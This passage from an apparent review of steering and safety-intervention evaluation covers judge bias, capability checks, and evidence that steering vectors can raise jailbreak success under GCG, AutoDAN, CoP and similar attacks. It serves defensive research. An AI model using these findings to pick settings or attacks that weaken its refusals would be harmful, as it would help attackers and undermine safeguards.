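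Pres and colleagues concluded that some interventions are less effective than earlier papers reported. Inference-Time Intervention did well on both wanted and unwanted text. Subtracting the hallucination vector mainly made false text less likely, which a single score for the difference between true and false text would not have shown. The vector for short-term thinking made both wanted and unwanted text less likely.

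That last result also shows a weakness of the metric. An edit that damages the model can make all sensible text less likely, and so score well on suppressing unwanted text, which a reader would notice only by checking both columns. Because Pres and colleagues rescaled each model's likelihoods separately, part of an overall drop in likelihood could be missing from both columns. They also acknowledge that GPT-4's wording may not be typical of Llama 2. Differences of 0.01 mean little, since each average covers about 25 continuations and is reported without an error margin.

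Later papers have followed the advice about open-ended tests more than they have adopted the likelihood method. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) tests seven behaviours with both multiple-choice questions and free-form answers scored by GPT-4. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports the probability of the target option only as a sanity check, because this measure generalises less well than open-ended results. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites the finding that CAA looks weaker under stricter evaluation.

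An external filter doesn't change any of the model's token probabilities, so a likelihood-based score would be the same with a perfect filter as with none.

### Perplexity

Evaluators mostly use perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy, to check that steering hasn't damaged the model's language. Pres and colleagues describe an earlier study that used it to measure the target behaviour instead. If steering towards weddings works, the model's perplexity on text about weddings should fall. They doubt that this method would suit behaviours such as factual accuracy, because it is hard to write a series of texts that show gradually more of such a behaviour.

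Logit adjustment can worsen perplexity without changing an answer. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and occur in real text in those proportions. Doubling every logit changes the probabilities to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Perplexity rises from 2.45 to 2.77, but a decoder that always picks the most likely token would produce the same text.

A good score can be equally misleading. Yeo and colleagues measured cross-entropy on ordinary text from two datasets, and their edit did about as little damage as the best alternative. But Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions, fell more than slightly. If the evaluator measures perplexity on the model's own output, a collapse may even look like an improvement, because a model that repeats one word with a probability of 0.99 at each step has a perplexity of only about 1.01.

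Repetition may also distort the watermark test of Si and colleagues, which measures the share of "green" tokens, which the watermark favours. In common schemes, the preceding token determines which tokens are green. A model that repeats one word would then get the same result at every step and score close to 0 or 1. This could explain why SEA for truthfulness lowered the 70-billion-parameter model's green share from 0.320 to 0.048. It would also explain why one combination of methods, with an MT-Bench rating of only 1.225, had a green share of 0.997.

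### Judge ratings

Of the quality scores, only the judge's rating exposed all three collapses, because the judge read whole answers. A judge can still score collapsed text wrongly when it rates the target behaviour instead of general quality. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) warns that strong steering often produces nonsense, which a judge may score as hallucination even though the steering has failed. The paper therefore adds a separate fluency rating, as AxBench does.

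How well a judge agrees with people depends on the model and its instructions. *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (2025) had three experts label 300 answers to requests for malicious software. On one measure of agreement with the experts, GPT-4o scored 80%, Llama 3.3 70B scored 69%, and GPT-4o-mini, the judge in AxBench, scored 67%.

Mu kept the judge model fixed and varied the procedure. On the 330 answers without explicit refusals, the JailbreakBench procedure, which asks for a single overall verdict, was 85.5% accurate, compared with 78% for a judge that called every attack a failure. The published rates imply that JailbreakBench counted about 85 successes and that the annotators agreed with only 55 of them. JADES, which divides each request into smaller questions and scores them separately, was 95.2% accurate and counted only about 10 successes that the annotators rejected, compared with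 about 30 for JailbreakBench. One of Mu's two datasets came from the designers of JADES, but JADES also did best on the other.

Neither dataset contains answers from steered models, so high agreement on them doesn't prove that a judge can score collapsed text correctly. *GuidedBench* (2025) lists garbled or endlessly repeated text among the kinds of answer that can cause misjudgements in jailbreak tests. A judge may also refuse to score an answer. For this reason, *Think Before Refusal* (2025) used phrase matching followed by human review, and Mu chose a judge model without safety restrictions.

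#### Length, position and format

Judge models are known to be biased by an answer's position and length, but these biases do not affect every test. Position bias arises when a judge compares two answers side by side. Si and colleagues avoided it by having each answer rated alone.

Their judge could still favour longer answers, since its instructions list depth and level of detail among the criteria. The results for Mistral-7B show no strong sign of this. DoLa-L shortened the average answer from 311 to 232 tokens and left the rating almost unchanged, while SAGE and Goal Prioritization produced shorter answers with higher ratings. However, better content could have offset a small preference for length.

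It is harder to rule out an effect of format on the scores. SAGE raised the MT-Bench rating of Llama 3.1 8B from 7.50 to 8.40 with Gemma 3 27B as the judge. When Ding and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate the same model's answers on a different benchmark, SAGE lowered the average from 4.56 to 4.44 out of 5. The different prompts may explain the disagreement, or one judge may give higher scores for a cautious style while the other gives lower ones. An evaluator could test the second explanation by removing any safety preamble from the answers, leaving the rest unchanged, and having both judges rate them again.

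### Floors and ceilings

Even a valid score can't register a change that it has no room for. If b is the baseline accuracy, s the accuracy with the intervention and c the accuracy of pure guessing, the share of measurable ability that the intervention removes is

(b − s) / (b − c)

Mistral-7B scores 0.556 on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 0.25. Goal Prioritization lowers the score to 0.328, which removes about 75% of the margin over guessing. Llama 2 7B already scores at the level of guessing, so it has no such margin to lose. SEA for bias lowers Llama 2 7B's MT-Bench rating from 6.96 to 1.53, but the model's MMLU accuracy only moves from 0.237 to 0.226, which is within sampling error.

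A low baseline doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks knowledge. Without an intervention, Llama 3.1 8B scored 45% on MMLU in the study by Si and colleagues and 75% in the one by Ding and colleagues. The two studies sampled different questions, but the 30-point gap probably reflects the format of the questions. A better format could therefore raise a low baseline enough for a capability check to detect a loss.

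A perfect baseline score hides improvements in the same way. The 70-billion-parameter model refused none of XSTest's harmless questions at baseline, so no method could lower its over-refusal rate on that test. A tie between two methods on such a test is not evidence about which is better.

### The smallest useful set

Three measurements would have caught all of these failures:

| Measurement | What it would have caught |
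|---|---|
| Judge ratings of open-ended answers to ordinary prompts, with the share of answers that reach the length limit | The three collapses, including the one that left TruthfulQA and MMLU nearly intact |
| Answers to harmful and harmless requests, sorted into refusals, usable answers and unusable text | Nonsense counted as compliance or as refusal, and helpful SAGE answers counted as refusals, if that is what happened |
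| A knowledge test with written answers, on which the baseline scores well above chance | The floor on Llama 2 7B, and losses caused only by the position of the answer |

The target behaviour also needs an open-ended test, because without one the corrigibility vector would still look successful. Sampling several answers per prompt would reveal a near tie like the one about the car, without access to likelihoods. Perplexity and likelihoods can still help explain why a method failed, but this set doesn't need them.

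A judge with a structured rubric can do the sorting, but people should check a sample from every method, because a judge that works on prompted answers may fail on steered ones. If someone reads 50 answers from one method and finds no mistakes in the labels, the judge's error rate on that method is probably below 6%. Checking 50 answers from each of eleven configurations on one model means reading 550 answers, which takes about nine hours at a minute each.

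## Do gains on ordinary prompts hold under attack?

Steering can make a model easier to attack even if the model still writes fluent answers, keeps its knowledge and refuses nearly every plain request for harmful help. People who want harmful help often disguise the request, and steering that barely affects how the model responds to plain requests may have a large effect on how it responds to disguised ones.

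### Steering a model to refuse less

Goyal and Daumé looked for this failure in steering meant to reduce over-refusal, such as refusing to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They tested five methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B. Four of the methods, DiffMean, LinearProbe, ReFT-r1 and SSV (supervised steering vector), add a direction to the activations. SSV trains its vector to make the wanted answers more likely. The fifth, PartialOR, finds a direction for mistaken refusal, subtracts some of its overlap with the direction for justified refusal, and removes the result from the activations.

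Each method learned from 256 examples. The wanted examples were harmless requests with helpful answers, and the unwanted ones were refusals of harmless requests that look harmful. In a second version, Goyal and Daumé also included refusals of harmful requests among the wanted examples, to try to protect justified refusals. PartialOR has a similar protection built in.

The attack test used 25 jailbreak prompts from a public collection, placed before 100 harmful requests, and Llama Guard 2 classified the answers as harmful or not. The table shows LinearProbe's effect on Llama 3.1 8B, with the protective examples included.

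| Test | Baseline | Steered | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests answered | 0.84 | 0.94 | +0.10 | +12% |
| Safety on plain harmful requests | 0.97 | 0.87 | −0.10 | −10% |
| Safety on harmful requests under attack | 0.55 | 0.25 | −0.30 | −55% |

In their text, Goyal and Daumé mostly give relative changes, such as a 35% to 55% drop in jailbreak robustness on this model. In absolute terms, the five methods lost between 0.19 and 0.30. Relative figures can mislead because the same absolute loss looks larger when the baseline is low. They also depend on whether one counts safe or unsafe answers. LinearProbe's loss of 0.30 cuts the share of safe answers by 55% but raises the share of unsafe answers by 67%, from 0.45 to 0.75.

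Safety under attack fell in all 20 combinations of method and model, by 0.05 to 0.30. For DiffMean, LinearProbe and ReFT-r1, the average loss across the four models was 0.17 with or without the protective examples. For SSV, the protective examples reduced the average loss from about 0.23 to 0.12, but they also reduced the average gain in harmless requests answered from about 0.16 to 0.10. The protective examples were all plain requests, so they didn't train the methods to recognize disguised ones.

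#### Is it the same change on a different part of the scale?

The baseline rate of safe answers to plain harmful requests is close to the maximum, so a moderate shift towards compliance has little visible effect on it. Odds make the two tests easier to compare. On plain requests, LinearProbe reduced the odds of a safe answer from Llama 3.1 8B from about 32:1 to about 7:1, a factor of 4.8. Under attack, it reduced them from 1.2:1 to 1:3, a factor of 3.7. Because these factors are similar, one general shift towards compliance could explain both results.

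This explanation doesn't work for Gemma. DiffMean lowered Gemma's safety under attack from 0.60 to 0.44. A general shift of that size would also have lowered its safety on plain requests from 0.92 to about 0.86, but that score rose to 0.96. So on at least one model, results on plain requests could not have predicted the loss under attack, even after allowing for the ceiling.

### Where disguised requests sit among the activations

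Goyal and Daumé attribute the loss to the geometry of the activations. They plotted Qwen's layer 20 activations at the last token of each prompt, along the two directions in which the activations varied most. Harmful requests with a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did, and plots for the other models looked similar. A vector that pushes harmless-looking activations towards compliance would therefore push these disguised requests the same way.

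The plots make this account plausible but don't establish it. They show only two directions out of thousands, and the directions with the most variance aren't necessarily the ones that control refusal. The same closeness could also explain why jailbreaks work on an unsteered model. A better test would check whether the disguised requests nearest the harmless ones are also the ones whose answers change after steering, but Goyal and Daumé don't report one.

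In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) applied CAA vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. None of the vectors was designed to affect refusal, but under two simple template-based attacks, some raised the attack success rate by as much as 57 points and others lowered it by as much as 50.

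They then measured how closely each vector aligned with the model's refusal direction. Under one of the attacks, this alignment accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest. Vectors that pointed away from refusal made attacks easier, and those that pointed towards it made them harder. One of the protective vectors also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests.

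Removing this overlap from the vectors typically removed only 15% to 25% of their effect on attacks, which suggests that the overlap is not the whole cause. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, the average change in attack success under one attack shrank from 20.6 to 17.4 points. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers restore the part they removed. The overlap may also accompany some other property of the vectors that causes more of the harm. For now, an operator can use the overlap as a warning sign, but removing it does not reliably fix the problem.

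Even a steering vector for formatting can weaken refusal. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 2 7B to answer in JSON, a structured data format. The share of plain harmful requests it answered rose from 0% to 11.5%. In two other models, they found that steering changed token probabilities most in the first few tokens of an answer, where a model usually starts to refuse or help.

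They also plotted activations in two dimensions and drew a line between harmful and harmless prompts. JSON steering moved 58.2% of the harmful prompts across the line, and a vector for general compliance moved 60.8%. Although these percentages are similar, the compliance vector caused the largest increases in harmful answers, so the percentage of prompts that cross the line is a poor guide to how much a vector increases harmful answers.

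### Misleading context in question answering

Goyal and Daumé found the same kind of failure in a task unrelated to refusal. Models asked to answer questions from a supplied document sometimes answer from memory instead. They steered the same four models to follow the document when it conflicts with the models' memory. They again included protective examples, which here were questions with no document, meant to be answered from memory.

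On Llama 3.1 8B, LinearProbe raised the share of answers that followed a contradicting document from 0.35 to 0.52. Accuracy without a document barely changed, from 0.49 to 0.48. The third test supplied a text on the right topic that did not answer the question, such as one naming the 1996 winner of a college basketball championship when the question was about 1994. LinearProbe lowered accuracy on this test from 0.46 to 0.21.

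All 20 combinations of method and model lost between 0.10 and 0.25 in accuracy on this test. With ReFT-r1, Qwen's accuracy fell from 0.25 to 0.01. The same failure could occur without an attacker, because a search tool could easily retrieve the wrong year's result.

The choice of training examples might explain this result, but the geometry of refusal can't. The model should follow every document in the training set, so the method had no examples of documents to ignore. In both experiments, the loss appeared on a kind of prompt that was missing from the training examples.

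### What an average over attacks hides

The experiments of Si and colleagues cover prompts and decoding methods as well as steering. They used two families of automated attack, GCG and AutoDAN, with results that differ greatly for some methods. These are the attack success rates on Mistral-7B:

| Method | GCG | AutoDAN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.780 | 0.760 | 0.770 |
| System prompt | 0.100 | 0.610 | 0.355 |
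| CAA, refusal vector | 0.390 | 0.105 | 0.248 |
| ROSE | 0.180 | 0.255 | 0.218 |
| Goal Prioritization | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.008 |

The system prompt cuts attack success by more than half on average, but it stops most GCG attacks and relatively few AutoDAN ones. The refusal vector has the opposite pattern, so a paper that tested only one attack family could rank either method first, depending on the family. The system prompt's pattern on Mistral also appears on Llama 3.1 8B, where the attack success rate was 0.055 for GCG and 0.525 for AutoDAN.

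An average across the two attack families gives the success rate of an attacker who picks a family at random and tries once. An attacker who can try both succeeds whenever either one works. With the system prompt, that attacker would succeed on at least 61% of requests, if the second family adds no new successes, and on at most 71%, if the two never succeed on the same request. For ROSE, the range is 25.5% to 43.5%. The worst-case score in a profile is the lower end of this range, so even that score can understate how often a persistent attacker succeeds.

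Averaging also understates an intervention's effect when one of the attacks rarely works. AutoDAN succeeds on only 1% of requests against unmodified Llama 2 7B, so its success rate can hardly fall further. The system prompt lowers GCG's success rate on that model by 10.5 percentage points, but the average across the two attack families falls by only 5 points.

### Attacks built for another configuration

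Si and colleagues generated their attack prompts first, then measured how well the prompts transferred to the models with interventions. This saves a lot of computation because the search doesn't have to be repeated for every method, but it gives only a lower bound on vulnerability. An attacker can reuse the same prompts, so the best available attack must succeed at least as often as these prompts do, and may succeed much more often.

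Phrase matching can also count useless text as a successful attack, so even the lower bound may be too high.

Transferred attacks can also make one method look better than another for reasons unrelated to safety. An automated search may fit an attack prompt so closely to the original configuration that any change to the input makes it fail. An evaluator could check this by adding a neutral system prompt of the same length as the safety prompt and counting how many attacks stop working. If most do, the low GCG success rate with the safety prompt is weak evidence that the safety prompt protects the model.

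Attackers can adapt to a defence by searching for what it misses, so one that resists older attacks may still fail against new ones.

Xiong and colleagues tested steered models against adaptive attacks, which revised each request using only the steered model's answers. The steering vector came from harmless data and was meant to make the models more willing to help. A classifier, rather than a list of phrases, judged the answers.

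On Llama 2 7B, the vector reduced refusals of harmless requests from 9% to 6%, or three requests in a sample of 100. But the success rate of an adaptive attack called CoP rose from 77% to 95%, or 72 more of the 400 harmful requests. The success rates of two other adaptive attacks, PAIR and TAP, rose from 10% to 20% and from 20% to 34%. Those tests used only 50 requests each, and neither increase is clearly distinguishable from chance in an unpaired comparison. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate of even plain harmful requests rose from 2% to 38.5%.

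The baseline figures show how much transferred attacks can underestimate a model's vulnerability. Against unmodified Llama 2 7B, Si and colleagues' transferred prompts succeeded in 1% of cases for AutoDAN and 39.5% for GCG, compared with 77% for CoP. The attacks and the scoring differ, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap. A clean comparison would run the same attack against the same defence twice, first with prompts built for the unmodified model and then with prompts built for the defended one.

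### Interventions that improve resistance

Steering doesn't always help attackers. Goyal and Daumé, and Xiong and colleagues, mostly tested vectors that push a model towards answering, whereas many other interventions push it towards refusing. Goal Prioritization stopped nearly all attacks from both families on Mistral-7B, but it caused heavy over-refusal. ROSE was more encouraging, cutting both attack success rates by about two thirds or more with little extra over-refusal. However, the MT-Bench rating fell from 8.18 to 7.16 with ROSE, and these tests haven't shown that the protection survives an attack aimed at ROSE itself.

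Another option is to include attacks in the data used to build the intervention. Goyal and Daumé mention this remedy but warn that it may not work on new attacks. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on Mistral-7B in *Steering Beyond the Support*. They built AlphaSteer, an existing steering defence, with examples from one, two, three or all six attack families. The table shows harmfulness scores in percent (lower is safer) for three of the families, and the average for those not used in training.

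| Families used in training | AutoDAN | GPTFuzzer | PAIR | Average of unseen families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 35.78 | 27.13 | 38.47 | 32.29 |
| GCG, AutoDAN | 1.89 | 24.39 | 37.45 | 29.23 |
| GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer | 1.52 | 4.21 | 35.66 | 29.58 |
| All six | 1.84 | 3.40 | 7.77 | none left |

The score for each attack family drops sharply when that family is added to the training data and hardly changes before that. An evaluator who tested the third version only on the three families it was trained on would find scores below 9%, but its average score on the other families is about 30%. Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had a reason to show AlphaSteer's weakness. But the table compares only versions of AlphaSteer, which makes the pattern harder to dismiss.

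Their own method simulates jailbreaks instead of using real ones. It takes the activations of harmful requests that the model refuses and shifts them in ways that would make the model comply. A small network then learns to push the shifted activations back towards refusal, with a heavy penalty for moving the activations of harmless requests. The two steps alternate, so the network keeps training on cases that it handles badly. The language model's weights don't change.

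Chen and colleagues report attack success rates mostly below 5% across three models and the six attack families. The method wasn't trained on any of these families, so this is stronger evidence of robustness than low rates on attacks used in training. But all six are established attacks, so these rates don't show how well the method would work against an attack designed to defeat it.

Xiong and colleagues also tried adding harmful prompts to the data used to build their compliance vector. In preliminary tests, the new vector kept the gain in helpfulness and left models less vulnerable to both plain harmful requests and adaptive attacks than the original vector did. Goyal and Daumé's protective examples helped much less, and the two results are hard to reconcile without testing both methods on the same models.

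Any claim that such a defence generalises depends on which attacks the evaluator holds back from training. TAP extends PAIR, so a defence trained on PAIR has been trained on something close to TAP. Leaving out both tests the defence against an unfamiliar attack more fairly than leaving out one. The evaluator must also test the exact configuration that the operator plans to release. Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating the test whenever the vector, the layers or the strength changes.

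## Can prompts, logit changes and activation edits be compared at equal strength and cost?

If each new strength needs its own test, then a finding that one method beats another holds only for the settings tested. In the study by Si and colleagues, Mistral-7B refused more harmful requests with Goal Prioritization than with ROSE, but it also refused about three times as many harmless ones. At a stronger setting, ROSE might have matched Goal Prioritization on both counts, or done worse. To compare the methods, an evaluator has to hold something equal, and that choice can determine which method performs better.

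### What a coefficient measures

CAA adds αv to each activation, so the size of the change depends on the length of v as well as on α. How much the change matters also depends on the length of the original activation. For example, if v has length 5 and α is 2, the added vector has length 10, which is 20% of an activation of length 50 but only 5% of one of length 200. Activations differ in length between layers and between models, so the same α can produce a much larger relative change in one layer or model than in another.

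*How Far Can You Steer?* therefore reports a relative strength alongside the coefficient:

η = ‖αv‖ / r

where r is the average length of the unsteered activations at that layer. This makes the size of the push comparable, but not its effect. When the paper steered one behaviour and measured the others, always with η at 0.20, the scores moved by about 0.036 on average at 42% of the model's depth and by 0.006 to 0.016 at the six other depths it tried.

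Coefficients differ even more between methods. When Yang and colleagues picked the best strength for each method on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the values for methods acting at the same layer ranged from 0.8 for DiffMean to 14 for RePS. Some methods don't have a single strength. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reduces the push on activations that already align with the wanted behaviour, and switches it off for prompts that are too unlike its training examples. For a method like this, the average push and the share of prompts that receive no push are more informative than the coefficient.

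In contrastive decoding, λ alone also doesn't determine the strength of the intervention. At the same λ, subtracting the logits from a mild reverse prompt has less effect than subtracting those from an extreme one.

A prompt has no coefficient. In the plots of Yang and colleagues, a steering method is a curve and a prompt is a single point. An evaluator with access to the logits could give the prompt a dial by running the model with and without it and mixing the two sets of scores:

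z = z_plain + λ(z_prompt − z_plain)

Setting λ = 0 gives the unprompted model, and λ = 1 gives the model with the ordinary prompt. But this method needs two computations per token, so prompting loses some of its compute advantage.

### Equal capability loss

The most common way to match methods is to fix the largest capability loss an operator would accept and compare the best effect each method achieves within that limit. The following numbers, in percentage points, are made up for illustration.

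| Setting | Extra harmful requests refused | Capability lost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 12 | 0.8 |
| Steering, α = 1 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Steering, α = 2 | 18 | 2.5 |
| Steering, α = 3 | 24 | 6.0 |
| Logit change, λ = 0.5 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Logit change, λ = 1 | 22 | 4.0 |

If the capability loss is limited to 1 point, the prompt gives the most extra refusals, with 12. Steering is best at a limit of 3 points, with 18, and the logit change is best at a limit of 5, with 22. If capability were ignored, steering at α = 3 would rank first. The result also depends on how closely the tested settings are spaced, because steering at α = 2.7 might have refused 22 extra requests at a loss of 5 points and tied with the logit change.

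The results of published comparisons depend on how much output degradation they allow. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) compares activation steering with its own method, FPCG. Steering produced significantly more outputs than FPCG that the evaluation discarded as incoherent or wrongly formatted. When the comparison was limited to strengths with less than 10% output degradation, the two methods had similar effects. Heyman and Vandeputte likewise report that their token-by-token steering has its clearest advantage over older activation methods when they control for coherence. It still trails prompting on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

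Strict quality limits favour weak methods, because a method that barely changes the text will pass any quality check. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* varied its minimum quality rating on a scale of 0 to 100. Below about 70, the limit made almost no difference and the ranking of methods stayed the same. Several methods with weak effects scored the same even under the stricter limits. At a limit of 90, the competing method Linear-AcT had no steering strength that met the limit on Gemma for one of five personality traits, so its average covered only the other four. Dropping the trait inflates the method's average if that trait was the hardest to steer. Counting it as zero effect would be fairer, since the operator would have to leave the model unsteered.

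An evaluator can also fix the size of the effect and compare the losses. In Yang and colleagues' results on 50 text concepts, their prompt raised the smaller Gemma model's concept rating by 0.96 on a scale of 0 to 2, and RePS raised it by 0.92. The rating for relevance to the instruction fell by 0.11 with the prompt and by 0.48 with RePS, so the prompt did much less harm for about the same effect. A-PSR, the version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method that edits every layer, raised the concept rating by 1.31 and lowered relevance by 0.48. Comparing it with the prompt at a gain of 0.96 would require testing A-PSR at a weaker setting, so results across a range of strengths are more useful than the best result alone.

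### A frontier with a fixed limit

*How Far Can You Steer?* applies the capability rule most carefully, though only to CAA. For each model and behaviour, it builds a vector from one set of examples and uses a second set to choose the layer. It first tries coefficients of 1 and −1 at every layer, then nine coefficients from −2 to 2 at each of the nine layers around the best one.

It then fixes the layer and checks each coefficient on MMLU, on the science questions of ARC-Challenge and on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. With L_k(α) as the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on benchmark k, a coefficient is allowed only if

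min over k of L_k(α) ≥ −ε

where ε is 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The paper selects the allowed coefficient with the largest behavioural gain, or zero if no other is both useful and allowed. It then freezes this operating point and tests it on new questions. If the setting fails, the paper records the failure and doesn't choose another.

Four models, seven behaviours and two directions of steering give 56 cases for each limit:

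| Permitted loss | Cases with a nonzero coefficient | Passed both tests on new questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

Across all the distinct nonzero settings, the average behavioural gain was nearly the same on the new questions (0.124) as on those used for selection (0.125). At the 1-point capability limit, 23 of the 24 settings kept a reliable gain, but only 9 stayed within the limit.

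Some of those failures may not be real losses. If steering changes 5% of the answers on a 1,500-question benchmark, with equal numbers gained and lost, the lower end of the confidence interval is still about −1.1 points, so a harmless setting would fail the 1-point test. The paper acknowledges that its confidence bounds may explain part of the low rate. A team that wants to enforce a 1-point limit needs several thousand questions per benchmark.

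#### Losses outside the protected set

The paper also tested the settings chosen under the 3-point limit on two measures not used to select them. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.2 points on average, more than three times the limit. Each setting was tried on only 64 problems, so the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%, with larger increases where η was larger.

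All three protected benchmarks ask the model to choose among given answers, whereas GSM8K requires it to write out a solution. Errors can build up over a written solution, which probably explains part of the gap. On Llama 3.1 8B, subtracting the refusal vector left 7 of 24 free-form answers unfinished after 4,096 tokens, and adding the hallucination vector left 5 of 24 unfinished. The paper excluded these prompts before a judge model rated the rest, so the ratings leave out some of the worst results.

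Tuning a method under a limit on benchmark losses selects settings that do well on the benchmarks the limit covers, so any remaining damage is more likely to be elsewhere. An evaluator who matches two methods on MMLU should therefore also compare how much each one reduces performance on a task neither was tuned on, preferably one with written answers.

### Equal divergence from the baseline

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far an intervention moves the model's next-token probabilities, without reference to any benchmark:

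D(P ‖ P_α) = Σ_i P(i) · log[ P(i) / P_α(i) ]

Here P is the distribution without the intervention and P_α the distribution with it. The measure works for prompts, logit changes and steering because all three change these probabilities. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) uses it to set the strength of steering, choosing the largest strength from a list of candidates whose divergence stays within a threshold.

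KL divergence ignores what the tokens mean. Suppose a model begins its answer with "Sure" 80% of the time and "Sorry" 20% of the time, and an edit swaps these probabilities. The divergence is 0.83 with natural logarithms. It would be the same if the words were "Sure" and "Certainly", although that swap would hardly matter to the user.

The divergence has to be measured on prompts unrelated to the target, because a large change on target prompts may be exactly what the operator wants. *How Far Can You Steer?* used 48 prompts from other behaviours to match each CAA vector with random directions that disturbed the model equally. The random directions had almost no effect on the target, while CAA produced an average gain of 0.124, so general disruption alone can't explain CAA's effect.

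Averaging KL over a whole answer favours methods that make a large change at a few decisive tokens and leave the others unchanged. Heyman and Vandeputte found that prompts tend to work this way. But a prompt that makes the model write a safety check first would score badly on this measure, no matter how good the answer that follows is.

### Equal over-refusal

For safety methods, an operator may care more about how many harmless requests the model refuses than about its MMLU score. Si and colleagues ran Goal Prioritization, the Llama 2 safety prompt and ROSE at only one setting each, but a simple calculation can make the three comparable. If the operator applies a prompt to a random share q of requests and uses the plain model for the rest, the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests each move a fraction q of the way from the plain model's rate to the rate with the prompt always applied.

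ROSE refused 12% of the harmless XSTest questions on Mistral-7B, compared with a baseline of 9%. The last two columns show the share of requests each method would have to be applied to for it to refuse 12% of these questions, and its refusal rate on HarmBench at that share.

| Method | HarmBench refusals, all requests | XSTest refusals, all requests | Share of requests | HarmBench refusals at that share |
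|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal Prioritization | 0.990 | 0.380 | 10% | 0.708 |
| Llama 2 safety prompt | 0.900 | 0.230 | 21% | 0.723 |
| ROSE | 0.825 | 0.120 | 100% | 0.825 |

The methods' order by refusal rate on harmful requests reverses when they are compared at equal over-refusal, with ROSE moving from the lowest rate at the default settings to the highest. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this. The safety prompt would match ROSE only if ROSE's true over-refusal rate were about 18%, nearly three standard errors above the measured 12%.

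Using a safety prompt at random would be unsafe in deployment, since an attacker could repeat a request until it ran without the prompt. A milder wording might also do better than random use of the strict one, so the last column is a rough estimate of what a tuned prompt could reach. Matching on over-refusal favours methods that degrade the model in other ways. For example, ROSE lowered Mistral's MT-Bench rating by about one point, and this comparison doesn't include that loss.

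### Equal tuning and equal data

If an evaluator tries 50 settings of one method and only one of another, the comparison mostly reflects the difference in tuning effort. Using published defaults, as Si and colleagues mostly did, avoids this bias, but a method can still gain an advantage if its default happens to suit the model being tested. For example, they used layer 13 for CAA. For refusal, *How Far Can You Steer?* also chose layer 13 on Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and a slightly later version of Mistral. For sycophancy on Llama 3.1, it chose layer 16. On Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers instead of 32, it chose layers 17 to 19 for all seven behaviours, so a default of 13 would have missed the best region.

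SEA was more fragile. Si and colleagues conclude that it is effective only on Llama 2 7B and Mistral-7B, and that the same settings fail to transfer to Llama 3.1 8B. For the bias version, BBQ accuracy rose by 2.3 points on Llama 2 and 2.6 on Mistral but fell by 11.1 on Llama 3.1. The two gains are small for a test of 1,000 questions, and the MT-Bench rating dropped sharply on both of those models. An operator therefore can't copy the settings from one model to another without testing them. The experiment doesn't show whether SEA would work on Llama 3.1 with other settings, such as a different number of edited layers.

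Tuning a steering vector takes far more work than building it. To choose a coefficient for one behaviour on one model, the procedure in *How Far Can You Steer?* requires about 35,000 answers, by a count of its steps, because the model answers 4,418 benchmark questions at each of eight nonzero strengths. Prompts need tuning too, but this work is easy to overlook because papers seldom report how many drafts came before the published prompt.

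#### How many examples each method had

Si and colleagues also compared methods that used very different amounts of data. The Llama 2 safety prompt needed no examples and Goal Prioritization needed two, while SEA used 2,000 pairs of demonstrations for truthfulness and 1,000 for bias. Only SEA's bias version used examples from BBQ's own training set, which gave it an advantage. A fairer comparison would give every method the same pairs or measure bias on a different benchmark.

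Yang and colleagues trained their methods on the same 72 contrastive pairs per concept, then repeated the training with fewer. DiffMean kept a relatively large share of its effect with only a few examples, whereas A-PSR, LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed more. These shares are relative to each method's own result with all the data, and DiffMean's was small. It might still be a sensible choice for a team with five examples, but probably not for one with a hundred.

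Yang and colleagues also chose each method's strength using the same questions they used to score it in English, and they concede that this may inflate the results. Methods tested at more strengths benefit most, and a prompt with only one version can't benefit, so the bias probably works against prompting in their study.

#### Examples in the test prompt

How a method is tested can matter as much as its settings. Chuang and colleagues' original evaluation of DoLa included worked examples in the prompt. When Si and colleagues repeated the evaluation with only the question, DoLa did little for truthfulness on most models. They think the missing examples probably contribute to the difference in results, but they didn't compare DoLa with and without them.

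Settling this would take four runs on the same model, with ordinary decoding and DoLa each tested with and without the examples. If DoLa helps only when the examples are there, an operator can add them to the system prompt and pay for the extra input tokens. If it doesn't help in either case, the cause lies in the models or the choice of layers.

### What the methods cost to run

Si and colleagues measured time and memory on MT-Bench questions, using the same type of GPU for all the smaller models. The results shown are for Llama 2 7B, and the last two columns are calculated from their measurements.

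| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Total time (s) | Time per output token (ms) | Peak memory above Base (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 85.6 | 323.5 | 8.62 | 26.6 | 0 |
| Goal Prioritization | 895.8 | 240.3 | 8.16 | 34.0 | 724 |
| CAA, refusal vector | 85.6 | 402.5 | 10.77 | 26.8 | 97 |
| SEA for truthfulness | 85.6 | 341.4 | 10.20 | 29.9 | 2,763 |
| SEA for bias | 85.6 | 462.8 | 13.06 | 28.2 | 374 |
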